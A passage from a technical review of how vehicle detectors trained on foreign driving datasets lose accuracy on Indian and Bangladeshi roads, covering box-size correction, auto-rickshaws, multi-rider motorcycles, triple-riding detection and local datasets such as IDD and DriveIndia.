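Wang and colleagues tested how common this is with five datasets: KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo and two more from the United States, Argoverse and Lyft. They converted all five to the same format, trained the LiDAR detector PointRCNN on each, and tested every version on every dataset. They scored only cars within 70 metres and in the front camera's view, then repeated the work with a second detector, PIXOR. Both detectors lost accuracy on datasets they had not been trained on.

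On Waymo, the PointRCNN trained on KITTI had an AP of 12.3, compared with 67.9 for the one trained on Waymo. On KITTI, the Waymo-trained detector scored 13.2, compared with 68.9 for the KITTI-trained one. Transfer within the United States worked much better. A detector trained on Lyft data from Palo Alto scored 53.2 on Waymo.

To find out whether the detectors were missing cars or boxing them badly, the team lowered the IoU threshold on KITTI. The scores of the detectors trained elsewhere rose quickly and, below a threshold of about 0.4, roughly matched the score of the locally trained one, so they were finding the cars but boxing them badly. The team then gave each detected car its true size but kept the predicted position and direction, which recovered most of the lost accuracy.

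| Trained on → tested on | No correction | True box sizes | Corrected for average size | Trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI → Waymo | 12.3 | 63.0 | 49.4 | 67.9 |
| Waymo → KITTI | 13.2 | 60.6 | 47.1 | 68.9 |

This could identify the problem but not fix it, because true sizes are not available on the road. The team's fix needs only the average size of cars in the new region. The average car is 3.89 metres long and 1.62 metres wide in KITTI, and 4.80 by 2.11 metres in Waymo. To adapt a KITTI detector to Waymo, the team added the differences in average size to the dimensions of every car box in the KITTI training data, stretched the laser points inside to fit, and trained the detector further on the altered scenes. This closed about two thirds of the gap.

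The shortcut of adding the same differences to the finished detector's output hardly helped on Waymo (13.1) and made results worse on KITTI (3.7). The detector already adjusts its boxes somewhat to the points it receives, so adding the full difference can overcorrect them.

The averages also explain why height matters. An average KITTI box placed inside an average Waymo car has an IoU of 0.62 from above, but only 0.53 once height is included. Similarly, the KITTI detector's AP on Waymo was 43.9 when the team compared boxes only from above and 12.3 when they included height.

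*MDT3D* (2023) objects that the correction needs measurements from labelled data in the new region, which are rarely available. Wang and colleagues had already partly addressed this by using car sales figures instead. New cars sold in the United States were on average 0.75 metres longer than those sold in Germany, close to the 0.78-metre difference in car length between KITTI and the other datasets. The correction worked only slightly less well with sales figures than with measurements from labelled data.

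Later work suggests that size explains some transfers much better than others. In *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*, Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues (2024) changed only the anchors, or template boxes, of detectors trained on Waymo, without retraining them. This raised the SECOND detector's AP for cars from 16.4 to 66.8 on KITTI, but only from 18.7 to 21.3 on nuScenes.

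The sensors may account for much of this difference. nuScenes used a 32-beam LiDAR, and Wang and colleagues counted about ten times as many laser points per car in Waymo. The cars are also similar in length, averaging 4.64 metres in nuScenes and 4.80 metres in Waymo, so there was less size error to fix.

The team behind the Eskandar study chose the anchors by testing them on labelled data from the new region, so the gain shows what is possible rather than what an engineer without labels could expect. The best anchors were also always smaller than the original ones, even where the new region's cars were larger. If the anchor just represented the average car, larger cars should have needed a larger anchor, so the learned corrections evidently interact with it in a less direct way.

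Adjusting the detector's boxes to the size of the average car in India would help with Indian cars but do little for auto-rickshaws, which are much smaller. Even an average KITTI car box, the smallest of the five, has an IoU of only 0.54 with an auto-rickshaw 2.6 metres long and 1.3 metres wide. The detector needs a separate class for auto-rickshaws, or enough examples to learn that some vehicles are this small.

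### Measured losses on Indian roads

Researchers in India noticed early on that detectors trained elsewhere did poorly there. *Embedded CNN based vehicle classification and counting in non-laned road traffic* (2019) reports that a model trained further on KITTI and on PASCAL VOC, a collection of general photographs, had very poor accuracy on images from the Delhi region. The paper gives three reasons: the training data had no auto-rickshaws, e-rickshaws or cycle-rickshaws; its trucks, buses and vans looked different; and vehicles that do not keep to lanes hide each other more often.

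Varma, Subramanian and colleagues (2018), in *IDD*, had already measured such a loss. IDD contains 10,004 labelled images from drives in and around Bengaluru and Hyderabad. The team compared it with Cityscapes, a similar dataset from Germany, using a segmentation model. Such a model gives a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The usual score is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class,

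IoU = pixels of that class that the model labels correctly ÷ pixels that either the model or the annotators give that class

and mIoU is the average over all classes. If annotators mark 80 pixels as car, the model marks 90, and 70 are the same, the IoU for cars is 70 ÷ (80 + 90 − 70) = 0.70. Varma and colleagues report it on a scale of 0 to 100.

The same model was trained separately on Cityscapes and IDD, then scored on 16 classes that both datasets label. On Indian roads, the model trained on Cityscapes scored 34, while the one trained on IDD scored 70. On Cityscapes, the model trained on IDD scored 49, while the one trained on Cityscapes scored 76.

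| Class | Cityscapes model on IDD | IDD model on IDD | IDD model on Cityscapes | Cityscapes model on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 58 | 89 | 85 | 94 |
| Person | 30 | 73 | 74 | 81 |
| Motorcycle | 47 | 80 | 34 | 60 |
| Truck | 30 | 79 | 16 | 56 |
| Bus | 19 | 78 | 17 | 78 |
| All 16 classes | 34 | 70 | 49 | 76 |

Scores fell 36 points from Germany to India and 27 points in the reverse direction. The second drop is plausibly smaller because IDD shows more variety. IDD also has twice as many labelled images as Cityscapes, which would help even if the traffic were the same. Cars and people account for much of the difference, because the IDD model detected both well in Germany. Bus detection failed about equally in both directions.

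The same asymmetry appeared with BDD100K, the American dataset. A model trained on it scored 32 on IDD, 38 points below the model trained on IDD. The IDD model scored 44 on BDD100K, 16 points below the model trained on BDD100K. Current models are more accurate than these older ones, so the gaps are better evidence of where transfer fails than of how large the loss would be today.

### Measured losses in Bengaluru

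In a more recent study, Sharma and colleagues trained five current detectors on UA-DETRAC, a dataset of Chinese highway traffic, and tested them on BMD-45, the 2026 collection of traffic-camera images from Bengaluru. They scored only cars, buses and vans, which both datasets label. The best detector, RT-DETRv2-X, reached a mAP of 33.6, compared with 83.8 when trained on BMD-45. All five detectors lost more than 20 points.

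The loss was much smaller in the reverse direction. On UA-DETRAC, RT-DETRv2-X scored 67.4 when trained on local data and 55.9 when trained on Bengaluru data. UA-DETRAC's larger number of boxes did not make up for its lower variety. Its 1.21 million boxes cover only about 8,250 vehicles at 24 locations, while BMD-45's 481,947 boxes come from 3,679 cameras.

In Wang and colleagues' study, the gap nearly closed when a loosely fitting box counted as a match. In Bengaluru, however, the detector trained in China scored only 44.5 even at an IoU threshold of 0.50, against 90.2 for the local one. Box size alone therefore can't explain the loss. The detector must also have missed many vehicles, given them the wrong class or raised false alarms.

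The team also trained detectors on IDD and on TrafficCAM, a small set of images from Indian traffic cameras. Both datasets include labels for auto-rickshaws. The table gives the best transferred score for each dataset next to the score of the same detector after local training. The rows cover different classes, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

| Trained on | Recorded in | Camera position | mAP on BMD-45 | Same detector trained on BMD-45 |
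|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA-DETRAC | China | fixed, above the road | 33.6 | 83.8 |
| IDD | India | on a car | 46.8 | 82.3 |
| TrafficCAM | India | fixed, above the road | 47.4 | 79.8 |

On a separate set of 3,000 expert-labelled Bengaluru images, the best detector trained on IDD scored 46 and the best one trained on TrafficCAM scored 39. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector that takes class names as text, scored 13 when tested "zero-shot", meaning without any training on local images.

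### How much of the loss comes from missing names

Detectors also do poorly on classes that the training and test datasets share, and adding "auto-rickshaw" to the class list would not fix that. The Cityscapes model had a class for buses but scored 19 on them in India. The detector trained on UA-DETRAC lost 50 points on cars, buses and vans.

Comparing scores only on shared classes does not completely remove the effect of missing classes. If a detector labels an auto-rickshaw as a van and the scoring counts this as a false positive, the score for vans falls. Bengaluru's streets are full of auto-rickshaws, so the effect could be considerable, but the published scores do not show how large it is. Auto-rickshaws are rare or absent in all five datasets used by Wang and colleagues, so their tests mostly avoid this complication, and accuracy for cars still fell sharply.

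A detector can also be marked wrong on a familiar vehicle if the test dataset labels it differently from the training dataset. Waymo puts trucks and cars in the same class, so a detector trained on it will tend to call a truck in KITTI a car, which counts as an error there. Wang and colleagues also found that Argoverse labels Ford F-Series pickups as cars, while nuScenes labels some of them as trucks.

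The IDD results are the clearest evidence that names are only part of the explanation. IDD has a class for auto-rickshaws, and some of its images come from Bengaluru itself, but detectors trained on it still scored 35 points lower on BMD-45 than locally trained ones. Sharma and colleagues attribute this mainly to the viewpoint. A camera on a car is one or two metres above the road and points straight ahead, whereas a traffic camera is four to eight metres up and points down at an angle. From there, vehicles appear smaller, show more of their roofs and block each other from view differently.

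This is also the main reason to be cautious about applying the BMD-45 figures to self-driving cars. A robotaxi moved from Phoenix to Bengaluru would keep its own sensors and viewpoint, so it would avoid that part of the loss. The test with UA-DETRAC, which also used fixed cameras, removes some of the difference in camera height but introduces a difference between highways and city streets.

TrafficCAM comes from the same country and type of camera as BMD-45, but training on it still left a gap of 32 points. It has only about 4,300 labelled images, and Sharma and colleagues found that these fall into fewer than ten tight visual clusters, which suggests few distinct camera views. A small or repetitive training set can therefore cause a gap that looks like a difference between regions.

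The size of the gap also depends on how the detectors are tested. When Sharma and colleagues mixed difficult images from UA-DETRAC and BMD-45 into one test set, RT-DETRv2-X scored 56 after training on UA-DETRAC and 64 after training on BMD-45. The gap shrank from 50 points to 8, partly because the mixed set includes many images from each detector's own dataset. The smaller gap doesn't mean that the detector trained on UA-DETRAC would do almost as well as the other on Bengaluru's streets.

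The labels may widen the gap. For BMD-45, volunteers corrected boxes that an RT-DETRv2-X model had already drawn, and that model had trained on local images. A detector trained on the corrected labels may reproduce that model's patterns, such as how tightly its boxes fit, and score higher on the validation images as a result. The team's 2025 study provides a partial check because paid experts labelled its 400 test images. On those images, Sharma and colleagues found a mAP of 40 for a detector trained on COCO and 67 for the same detector after local training, counting only cars, buses and trucks. This 27-point gap is smaller than the one in the UA-DETRAC test, but the two studies also differ in their training data and classes.

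The comparison between Cityscapes and IDD comes closest to what a self-driving car would face, since both datasets used forward-facing cameras on cars. Even these two datasets differed in size, lighting and road condition as well as in vehicles.

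## Riders, passengers and loads on two and three wheels

Indian driving data contain thousands of motorcycles and people, but may not include a single scooter carrying two adults, two children and a gas cylinder. Here, "rider combination" means a two- or three-wheeler together with the people and loads on it. Most class lists have no name for an unusual combination, so annotators label it as an ordinary motorcycle or cyclist, which makes it a case of within-class rarity.

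### How common parts make a rare combination

Suppose that 2% of the two-wheelers in a city carry three people, 3% have someone sitting sideways and 5% carry a large load. If these features were independent of each other, the share with all three would be

0.02 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000

Even if nuScenes had come from this city, one would expect only about 0.4 of its 12,617 motorcycle boxes to show such a combination.

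In real traffic, these features are not independent, which can raise or lower the result. *Detecting motorcycle helmet use with deep learning* (Siebert and Lin, 2019) used roadside video from seven cities in Myanmar, where more than 80% of road users ride motorcycles. Annotators recorded how many people each of 10,180 motorcycles carried, where they sat and whether they wore helmets. About 55% of the motorcycles carried only a driver, so they could not have a sideways passenger. If the same were true in the imagined city, the 3% of motorcycles with someone sitting sideways would all be among the 45% with passengers. They would make up 6.7% of that group, which raises the result to about 7 in 100,000. Large loads could lower the result, because three people leave little room for one. If only 1% of motorcycles with three people also carried a large load, the result would fall to about 1 in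 100,000.

Such an error can be large, as the helmet records show. Among the 3,758 motorcycles with a driver and one passenger in the usual seat, 72% of drivers and 64% of passengers wore a helmet. If passengers' helmet use were independent of drivers', only the passenger would have worn one on about 675 motorcycles. The actual number was 129, so multiplying the shares gives a figure about five times too high. Multiplication is a quick way to see why a combination is scarce, but a recording team can't use it to work out how many hours to drive.

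### Where the box around a rider ends

Datasets differ in whether they label the rider of a motorcycle or bicycle as part of the vehicle. nuScenes puts both in one box and records whether there is a rider as an attribute, which Supervisely, a maker of labelling software, describes as a property that can change while the category stays the same. *IDD-3D* (Dokania, Abdul Hafez and colleagues, 2022), an Indian LiDAR dataset, uses different classes for ridden and riderless vehicles. DriveIndia, a set of camera images from Indian roads, labels riders separately from their vehicles.

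| Dataset | Label for a person riding a bicycle or motorcycle |
|---|---|
| KITTI, Waymo | "cyclist", one box for the bicycle and its rider |
| nuScenes | "bicycle" or "motorcycle", one box, with an attribute for the rider |
| Cityscapes, IDD | "rider" and the vehicle, as two objects |
| DriveIndia | rider and vehicle, as two objects |
| IDD-3D | "MotorcycleRider" or "ScooterRider" |
| BMD-45 | bicycle or two-wheeler, one box that includes the rider |

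None of these labels gives the number of people aboard. With separate rider labels, a researcher can count the riders in an image but cannot tell which of them share a motorcycle.

The choice of box also affects scores. Suppose that a motorcycle seen from behind is 1.1 metres high, or 1.7 metres with its rider, and that both boxes have the same width and the same bottom edge:

IoU = 1.1 ÷ 1.7 = 0.65

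More exactly, it is 0.647, which passes at thresholds of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 and fails at the other seven, from 0.65 to 0.95. A detector that found every motorcycle and fitted its boxes perfectly to the vehicles alone would have an AP of 30 on a dataset whose boxes include the rider.

For this reason, Sharma and colleagues left bicycles and two-wheelers out of their comparison between IDD and BMD-45. They took IDD's boxes from pixel outlines, which usually cover only the vehicle. The 35-point loss reported above for detectors trained on IDD therefore does not cover two-wheelers, one of the most common kinds of vehicle in Bengaluru. Their comparison with TrafficCAM, however, included motorcycles.

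In IDD-3D, detectors find ridden vehicles much more reliably than riderless ones. CenterPoint, a LiDAR detector, had an AP of 59.3 on motorcycles with riders and 23.7 on motorcycles without. For scooters, the scores were 66.3 and 42.4. The other detectors that Dokania and colleagues tested showed the same pattern. A rider makes the object taller and returns more laser points, and parked motorcycles often stand in rows and hide each other, but the published scores do not separate these causes. When the team merged the four classes into one, CenterPoint's AP was 69.5, compared with an average of 47.9 for the separate classes. Merging removes the penalty for confusing a scooter with a motorcycle, but it also hides the weak result on riderless vehicles. AP for the merged class fell with distance, from 83.7 within 10 metres to 19.8 beyond 25 metres.

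If a dataset keeps separate boxes and records which ones belong together, software can draw either joint or separate boxes as needed. The labelling standard from ASAM, an industry standards body, allows annotators to mark such relations, for example between a pedestrian and a bicycle.

### Accuracy by number of people aboard

KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo, IDD and IDD-3D do not report accuracy by the number of people on a two-wheeler. Siebert and Lin's Myanmar study comes closest, although its cameras stood at the roadside, about 2.5 metres above the ground. They trained RetinaNet on 636 ten-second clips and tested it on 182 more from the same places. They drew one box around each motorcycle and everyone on it, and gave each arrangement of people and helmets its own class.

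The table groups their classes by the number of people. Each AP is the average of the published class scores, weighted by the number of test boxes.

| People aboard | Motorcycles | Share | Test boxes | Average AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,647 | 55.5% | 38,097 | 81.9 |
| 2 | 3,832 | 37.6% | 22,861 | 65.5 |
| 3 | 605 | 5.9% | 3,113 | 14.2 |
| 4 or 5 | 96 | 0.9% | 518 | 10.1 |

Only part of the fall from 81.9 to 14.2 comes from the number of people. A box with the right number of people and one wrong helmet counts as an error, and each extra person doubles the number of possible helmet patterns. RetinaNet scored 20.4 on a helmeted driver with a bareheaded passenger, a class with 10,729 training boxes, and 28.0 on three bareheaded people, a class with half as many. These scores also do not measure how often the detector missed a motorcycle altogether, since it may have found the motorcycle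 and given it the class for two people.

The study also shows why a separate class for each combination soon becomes impractical. Of the 36 classes, 16 had fewer than ten motorcycles each. Thirteen had no examples in the test clips, so they have no score. Four appeared only in the test clips, and RetinaNet scored 0 on all of them. These problems barely affect Siebert and Lin's overall score of 72.3, which weights each class by its number of boxes. The team chose clips in which an older detector had found the most motorcycles, so the class frequencies describe busy roads better than typical ones.

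### Matching riders to motorcycles

A program that detects people and motorcycles separately has to match each rider to a motorcycle. In dense traffic, the box around one motorcycle often overlaps people on the next one. Riders also hide each other. From the side, the driver and the last passenger cover much of anyone between them, especially a child. From directly behind, the last passenger may hide all but the heads of the other riders.

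Non-maximum suppression, which removes duplicate detections, can then delete people the detector has found. Three riders of similar height, seen from behind, have nearly the same bounding box, so it may keep one and delete the other two.

Goyal, Subramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting, Tracking and Counting Motorcycle Rider Traffic Violations on Unconstrained Roads*, made an early attempt to solve this for a camera on a moving vehicle. Their program worked in three steps:

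1. A detector found riders and motorcycles. The team trained it on motorcycles first and added riders later, because the two overlap so much that a detector trained on both at once confused them.
2. A small neural network took the box of a motorcycle and the boxes of up to five people overlapping it, and drew a trapezium around the combination. The slanted top and bottom fit a motorcycle seen at an angle more closely than a rectangle does, so less of a neighbouring rider falls inside.
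3. The program assigned each rider to the trapezium with the greatest overlap and counted the riders in each one.

The team took most of its images from IDD and first had to correct the labels. Some boxes contained several riders, because a box drawn to include one rider's legs can easily include the next rider too. The team fixed these by hand. Where only a rider's head was visible, another small network, trained on fully visible riders, estimated the full box from the head's position and size.

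Precision for triple riding (three or more people on one motorcycle) rose from 41.7% with a rectangle to 73.8% with the trapezium. With the improved detector, precision was 84.4% and recall 73.1%. Goyal and colleagues report 42 instances of triple riding in 310 test images, although the published recall figures fit a total of 52 better. With so few cases, one motorcycle changes recall by about two percentage points under either total. The team had added 50 test images from a web search because triple riding was rare in IDD.

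### DashCop

*DashCop* (Rawat, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) returned to the problem at the same institute in Hyderabad. The team recorded and labelled RideSafe-400, a dataset of 400 dashcam videos, each 60 to 72 seconds long. Annotators drew boxes around riders, motorcycles and each combination as a whole, and gave all the boxes in a combination the same number. The dataset has 354,000 boxes around combinations but only 311,000 around riders, which suggests that many riders have no box of their own. Annotators were told to skip anything they could not identify with confidence, and the team deleted very small boxes.

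DashCop predicts outlines instead of relying only on boxes. For each rider, it predicts the rider's own outline and that of the motorcycle underneath. For each motorcycle, it predicts its own outline and that of everyone on it. A rider and a motorcycle belong together if these predictions agree:

association score = ½ × (IoU₁ + IoU₂)

IoU₁ compares the motorcycle's outline with the one predicted from the rider. IoU₂ compares the rider's outline with the one predicted from the motorcycle, but only inside the rider's box. If the two values are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.7.

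This method correctly associated 84.0% of combinations. The trapezium method scored 59.3% with the 2022 detector but 81.7% with DashCop's, and simple box overlap scored 80.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from better detection of riders and motorcycles, and only a few points came from the new way of matching them.

To detect triple riding, Rawat and colleagues trained a classifier to look at the vehicle and its riders together and choose between zero, one, two and three riders, rather than detecting each rider and counting them. They used 200 videos for training, 100 for tuning and 100 for testing, and compared several approaches.

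| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues' 2022 method | 32.3% | 1.5% |
| Counting riders | 54.9% | 14.6% |
| Detecting heads, with or without a helmet | 65.9% | 59.6% |
| Classifying the whole combination | 69.2% | 66.3% |
| Classifier combined with rider count | 59.5% | 75.3% |

The hidden middle rider could explain the gap between counting riders and detecting heads, since a head often remains visible when the body does not. The 2022 method's drop from 73% recall to 1.5% is harder to interpret. The earlier test used selected still images, while this one used continuous video of dense traffic, and the team behind the competing method made the comparison. The drop is good evidence that the earlier result did not carry over to new recordings, but weak evidence about why.

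DashCop reports triple riding if the classifier finds it in at least one frame. This helps when the middle rider is visible only briefly, but it also creates more chances for a false alarm. If each frame had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the frames were independent, a motorcycle visible for 50 frames would have a 39% chance of being wrongly reported. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower.

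In most of the missed cases that Rawat and colleagues show, too little of the middle rider is visible. Glare and motion blur caused further misses. Most false alarms involved partly hidden motorcycles, often at a distance. In one helmet error, the program assigned a pedestrian to a nearby motorcycle.

Both systems were built for traffic enforcement, not for self-driving cars. Goyal and colleagues designed theirs for police vehicles, and DashCop also reads number plates and prepares tickets for an officer to check. Annotators even labelled turbans as helmets so that the program would not report the people wearing them. An enforcement system can wait for a clear frame and ignore uncertain detections, whereas a car has to react to the first usable view. When DashCop misses a case of triple riding, it may still have detected the motorcycle and two of its riders, so its 66% recall does not mean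 that a car would miss a third of these motorcycles.

### Cargo bikes, trailers, wheelchairs and ridden animals

Similar problems arise with cargo bikes, bicycle trailers, wheelchairs, ridden animals and e-scooters carrying two people, but far less data exists on them. KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo publish no separate detection rate for any of them.

A benchmark can count a detection as correct even when the box leaves out a child in a bicycle trailer. Suppose the bicycle is 1.8 metres long, the trailer and its hitch add 1.5 metres, and both are equally wide. Seen from above, a box around the bicycle alone has an IoU of 1.8 ÷ 3.3 = 0.55 with a box around the whole combination, which passes a threshold of 0.5. If the dataset labels the trailer separately, the detector can miss the trailer and still get full credit for the bicycle. Cargo bikes are less of a problem when the cargo sits within the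 frame, but a long one with a box in front also extends well beyond the shape of an ordinary bicycle.

The nuScenes benchmark does not score wheelchair users or people on e-scooters, and the labels also miss some combinations of people. The wheelchair class does not record when a companion is pushing the chair, so that two people are moving together. The e-scooter classes in nuScenes and *Mixed Signals* have no separate category for two people on one scooter. From the front, the two riders' boxes overlap almost completely, so a detector that treats them as pedestrians may report only one.

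nuScenes has an animal class that would cover a ridden horse, but its benchmark does not score that class. Waymo includes ground animals in its pixel labels but not in its box labels. A detector limited to Waymo's box classes could report the rider as a pedestrian but would have no correct label for the horse.

### What a wrong count or type changes for the car

For a self-driving car, the number of people on a motorcycle matters less than the space they take up, because a bounding box that encloses everyone gives the car most of what it needs to keep clear. Missing a load that sticks out is more serious than miscounting riders. If a scooter 0.7 metres wide carries a centred board 1.6 metres wide, the board extends 0.45 metres beyond the scooter on each side. If the car's bounding box covers only the scooter and the car leaves a gap of one metre, it will pass 0.55 metres from the board.

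The type of vehicle matters for predicting speed. Caesar and colleagues report that moving pedestrians in nuScenes averaged 1.3 metres per second and moving bicycles 4, or 3.9 and 12 metres over three seconds. If a car misclassifies an e-scooter rider travelling at that bicycle speed as a pedestrian and predicts walking pace, its three-second prediction could be about eight metres short. The error should shrink once the car has measured the rider's speed over several frames, unless a change of label makes it discard those measurements, as happened in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

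Two-wheelers are hard to predict even when a detector labels them correctly. In the 2019 nuScenes results, PointPillars misjudged the heading of motorcycles by an average of 45 degrees, compared with 11 degrees for cars. The camera-based MonoDIS misjudged motorcycles' speed by 3.2 metres per second. Hassanin, Alsheikh and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Autonomous Riding* that riders often ride on pavements, share lanes informally and do not keep to lanes of their own. They attribute missed detections partly to the low share of two-wheelers in KITTI and nuScenes, which they put at up to 12%. In the nuScenes box counts given earlier, bicycles and motorcycles together make up 2.1%.

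Newer datasets record these movements from the two-wheeler itself. For *MOTOR*, Paturkar, Gangisetty and Jawahar (2026) collected 25 hours of riding by 16 people in India, using front, rear and helmet cameras and recording eye tracking, speed and lean angle. They labelled 12 kinds of manoeuvre, with 173 cases of weaving through traffic and 161 of swerving or slowing to avoid an obstruction. The average avoidance manoeuvre took 2.8 seconds, which leaves little time for a car behind to notice a mistaken prediction. *MotoVerse* (2026) offers more than 50 hours of video from a two-wheeler in India, covering about 700 kilometres. Both can help researchers model how riders move, but they are less useful for teaching a car to recognise a loaded scooter ahead, because they were not filmed from a car and do not focus on how many people or what load each vehicle carries.

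Passengers and loads can also change how a two-wheeler moves. A heavily loaded motorcycle may accelerate more slowly, need more room to stop and wobble at low speed. A parcel or passenger may also fall off, and a car following 11 metres behind at 40 kilometres per hour would reach that spot in about one second. The car could leave a larger gap if it detected the load beforehand, but none of the labelling rules compared here includes a label for whether a two-wheeler is carrying a load.

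## Collecting and labelling data in the region itself

The most direct remedy is to record traffic where the car will drive and label what appears in the recordings. The developers then add a class such as "auto-rickshaw" to the class list and give the detector an extra output for it.

Training from scratch starts with random weights (the adjustable numbers in the network) and uses only local recordings. Fine-tuning starts with a detector already trained on a large foreign dataset, replaces its class outputs and continues training on local images. Edges, tyres and road surfaces look similar everywhere, so fine-tuning should need fewer local labels than training from scratch. A team can also mix local and foreign images in one training set, but only if each label means the same thing in all the datasets.

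Fine-tuning on a few thousand images can produce good results. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned COCO-trained detectors on about 2,700 expert-labelled images from Bengaluru's traffic cameras. The best one reached a mAP of about 70 over 14 local classes on roughly 300 held-out images. The 3,000 images came from only about 200 cameras, so the detector had probably trained on many of the views it was tested on, and a new junction would be harder.

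### Datasets from India and Bangladesh

Several teams in South Asia have published datasets with local class lists. *DriveIndia* (Kumar, Reddy and Rajalakshmi, 2025) describes the largest dataset in the table below, recorded with cameras on passenger cars. In *Bangladeshi Native Vehicle Detection in Wild*, Saha, Islam and colleagues (2024) built the BNVD dataset from phone and action-camera pictures and YouTube videos. *RSUD20K* (2024) also covers Bangladesh, from the driver's point of view. For the newest dataset, described in *Eyes All Around*, Darshan, Rajesh and Kumari (2026) used a LiDAR in Bengaluru.

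| Dataset | Year | Recorded in | Labelled | Sensors | Local classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDD | 2018 | Bengaluru, Hyderabad | 10,004 images | cameras | auto-rickshaw, animal |
| IDD-3D | 2022 | Hyderabad | 15,500 LiDAR frames | LiDAR, six cameras | "TourCar", probably auto-rickshaws |
| BadODD | 2024 | nine districts of Bangladesh | 9,825 images | smartphones | auto-rickshaw, pedal three-wheeler, cart |
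| BNVD | 2024 | 17 districts of Bangladesh | 17,326 images | phones, action camera, online video | rickshaw, CNG, easybike, bhotbhoti and others |
| RSUD20K | 2024 | Bangladesh | over 20,000 images | camera | local vehicles and road users |
| DriveIndia | 2025 | southern India | 66,986 images | cameras | auto-rickshaw, pushcart, tractor |
| Darshan and colleagues | 2026 | Bengaluru | 5,200 LiDAR frames | LiDAR | none |

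IDD also has a separate version for object detection. The dataset-hosting site DatasetNinja dates it to October 2023 and lists about 47,000 images and 40 classes. Saha and colleagues mention CARL-D, a dataset from Pakistan with 15,000 images from more than 100 cities and 25 classes of vehicles and road signs.

Other collections are much smaller. *BanglaRoad* (2026) has 1,440 images, including altered copies of the originals. Its classes include the Nosimon, a farm vehicle that local workshops build. *Auto-RickshawImageBD* (Roy, 2025) has 1,331 images, collected for auto-rickshaws alone.

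A dataset recorded locally may still lack classes for local vehicles. Darshan and colleagues mention auto-rickshaws among the traffic on the streets they recorded, but their six classes are car, pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist, truck and bus. Auto-rickshaws are therefore either unlabelled or labelled as another class, so even a high score on this dataset would not show how well a detector handles them. Other researchers cannot relabel the data because the team's contracts with its industrial partner prevent its release.

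### Auto-rickshaws and pushcarts in DriveIndia

Kumar and colleagues drove for more than 120 hours and 3,400 kilometres on city streets, highways and rural roads. They labelled about 471,000 objects in 24 classes, 12 of them vehicles. The other classes include potholes, speed bumps, traffic signs and animals. They used 80% of the images for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

YOLOv8, the best of six detectors, reached a mAP of 78.7 on the test images at an IoU threshold of 0.50. The per-class scores come from the 6,700 validation images. This table shows ten of the 24 classes.

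| Class | Validation boxes | AP at IoU 0.50 | AP averaged over IoU 0.50 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | 9,795 | 94.7 | 70.3 |
| Car | 11,959 | 94.5 | 81.9 |
| Auto-rickshaw | 3,242 | 94.0 | 80.3 |
| Tractor | 178 | 84.3 | 63.3 |
| Ambulance | 20 | 78.0 | 65.9 |
| Animal | 135 | 76.9 | 47.1 |
| Pedestrian | 11,806 | 75.4 | 50.1 |
| Bicycle | 80 | 64.5 | 45.5 |
| Police vehicle | 10 | 51.1 | 47.0 |
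| Pushcart | 29 | 39.1 | 20.6 |

The detector found auto-rickshaws about as well as it found cars, even though the dataset has about a quarter as many of them. It also placed their boxes almost as accurately, measured by the stricter average. The shape of an auto-rickshaw doesn't make it hard to detect once a detector has trained on enough examples.

Pushcarts are also common on Indian streets, but DriveIndia contains few of them. If they are as frequent in the training images as in the validation images, the training set has about 230 pushcarts, compared with about 26,000 auto-rickshaws. Pushcarts also look different depending on what the vendor has piled on them. The local dataset therefore has its own long tail, which includes pushcarts, ambulances and police vehicles.

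As with the Bengaluru traffic cameras, objects seem easier to detect when they have a distinctive shape and don't closely resemble another class. Tractors scored higher than pedestrians, although they had only a small fraction as many labelled boxes. Kumar and colleagues attribute the low score for bicycles to their resemblance to motorcycles and to other objects blocking them from view.

These results probably overstate the detectors' performance somewhat. The team removed badly blurred images from the validation and test sets, but a detector in a car has to handle such images. The labelling rules also excluded small projecting parts and accessories from the box, so a detector could score well without enclosing a small load that sticks out.

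### How little 20 ambulances can prove

DriveIndia's validation set contains 20 ambulances. Suppose a detector finds 16 of them, a recall of 80%. Its recall on all ambulances in similar traffic could be quite different, because 20 is a small sample. A common way to estimate the plausible range is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share found, n is the number of ambulances, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 20, this becomes

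(0.896 ± 0.200) ÷ 1.192 = 0.58 to 0.92

The result is compatible with a detector that finds anywhere from about 60% to 92% of ambulances. For a detector that found 94% of the 3,242 auto-rickshaws, the interval would be about 93% to 95%.

The team would need roughly 250 ambulances to narrow the range for them to about five points either way. At DriveIndia's rate of 20 ambulances per 6,700 images, the team would have to label about 84,000 images for testing alone, more than the whole dataset contains. This assumes that the 250 ambulances come from separate encounters, not repeated images of the same few.

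The interval applies to the share of objects found, not to AP, which also depends on false alarms and confidence scores. But the AP of 78.0 for ambulances is based on the same 20 boxes, and the AP of 51.1 for police vehicles on 10, so the two scores are weak evidence of which vehicle type is harder to detect.

### Class-by-class results in IDD-3D

DriveIndia has no LiDAR, so researchers need a dataset such as IDD-3D to test whether local training works equally well for detectors that use laser points. Dokania and colleagues recorded more than five hours of daytime traffic in two sessions in Hyderabad for IDD-3D, then selected 150 ten-second sequences to label. These cover about 25 minutes and contain 223,000 boxes.

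The team trained detectors from scratch and also fine-tuned versions pretrained on nuScenes or KITTI. Fine-tuning could reuse only the layers the old and new networks shared, because the datasets differ in their classes and in what each laser point records. The table gives AP for objects within 30 metres. A match needed an IoU of at least 0.5 for vehicles, 0.4 for two-wheelers and 0.3 for pedestrians.

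| Class | CenterPoint, from scratch | CenterPoint, nuScenes first | SECOND, from scratch | SECOND, KITTI first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 65.3 | 67.0 | 69.9 | 68.5 |
| Bus | 59.1 | 78.5 | 59.1 | 49.7 |
| Truck | 68.8 | 72.2 | 65.1 | 68.1 |
| Van | 9.6 | 12.7 | 1.3 | 15.8 |
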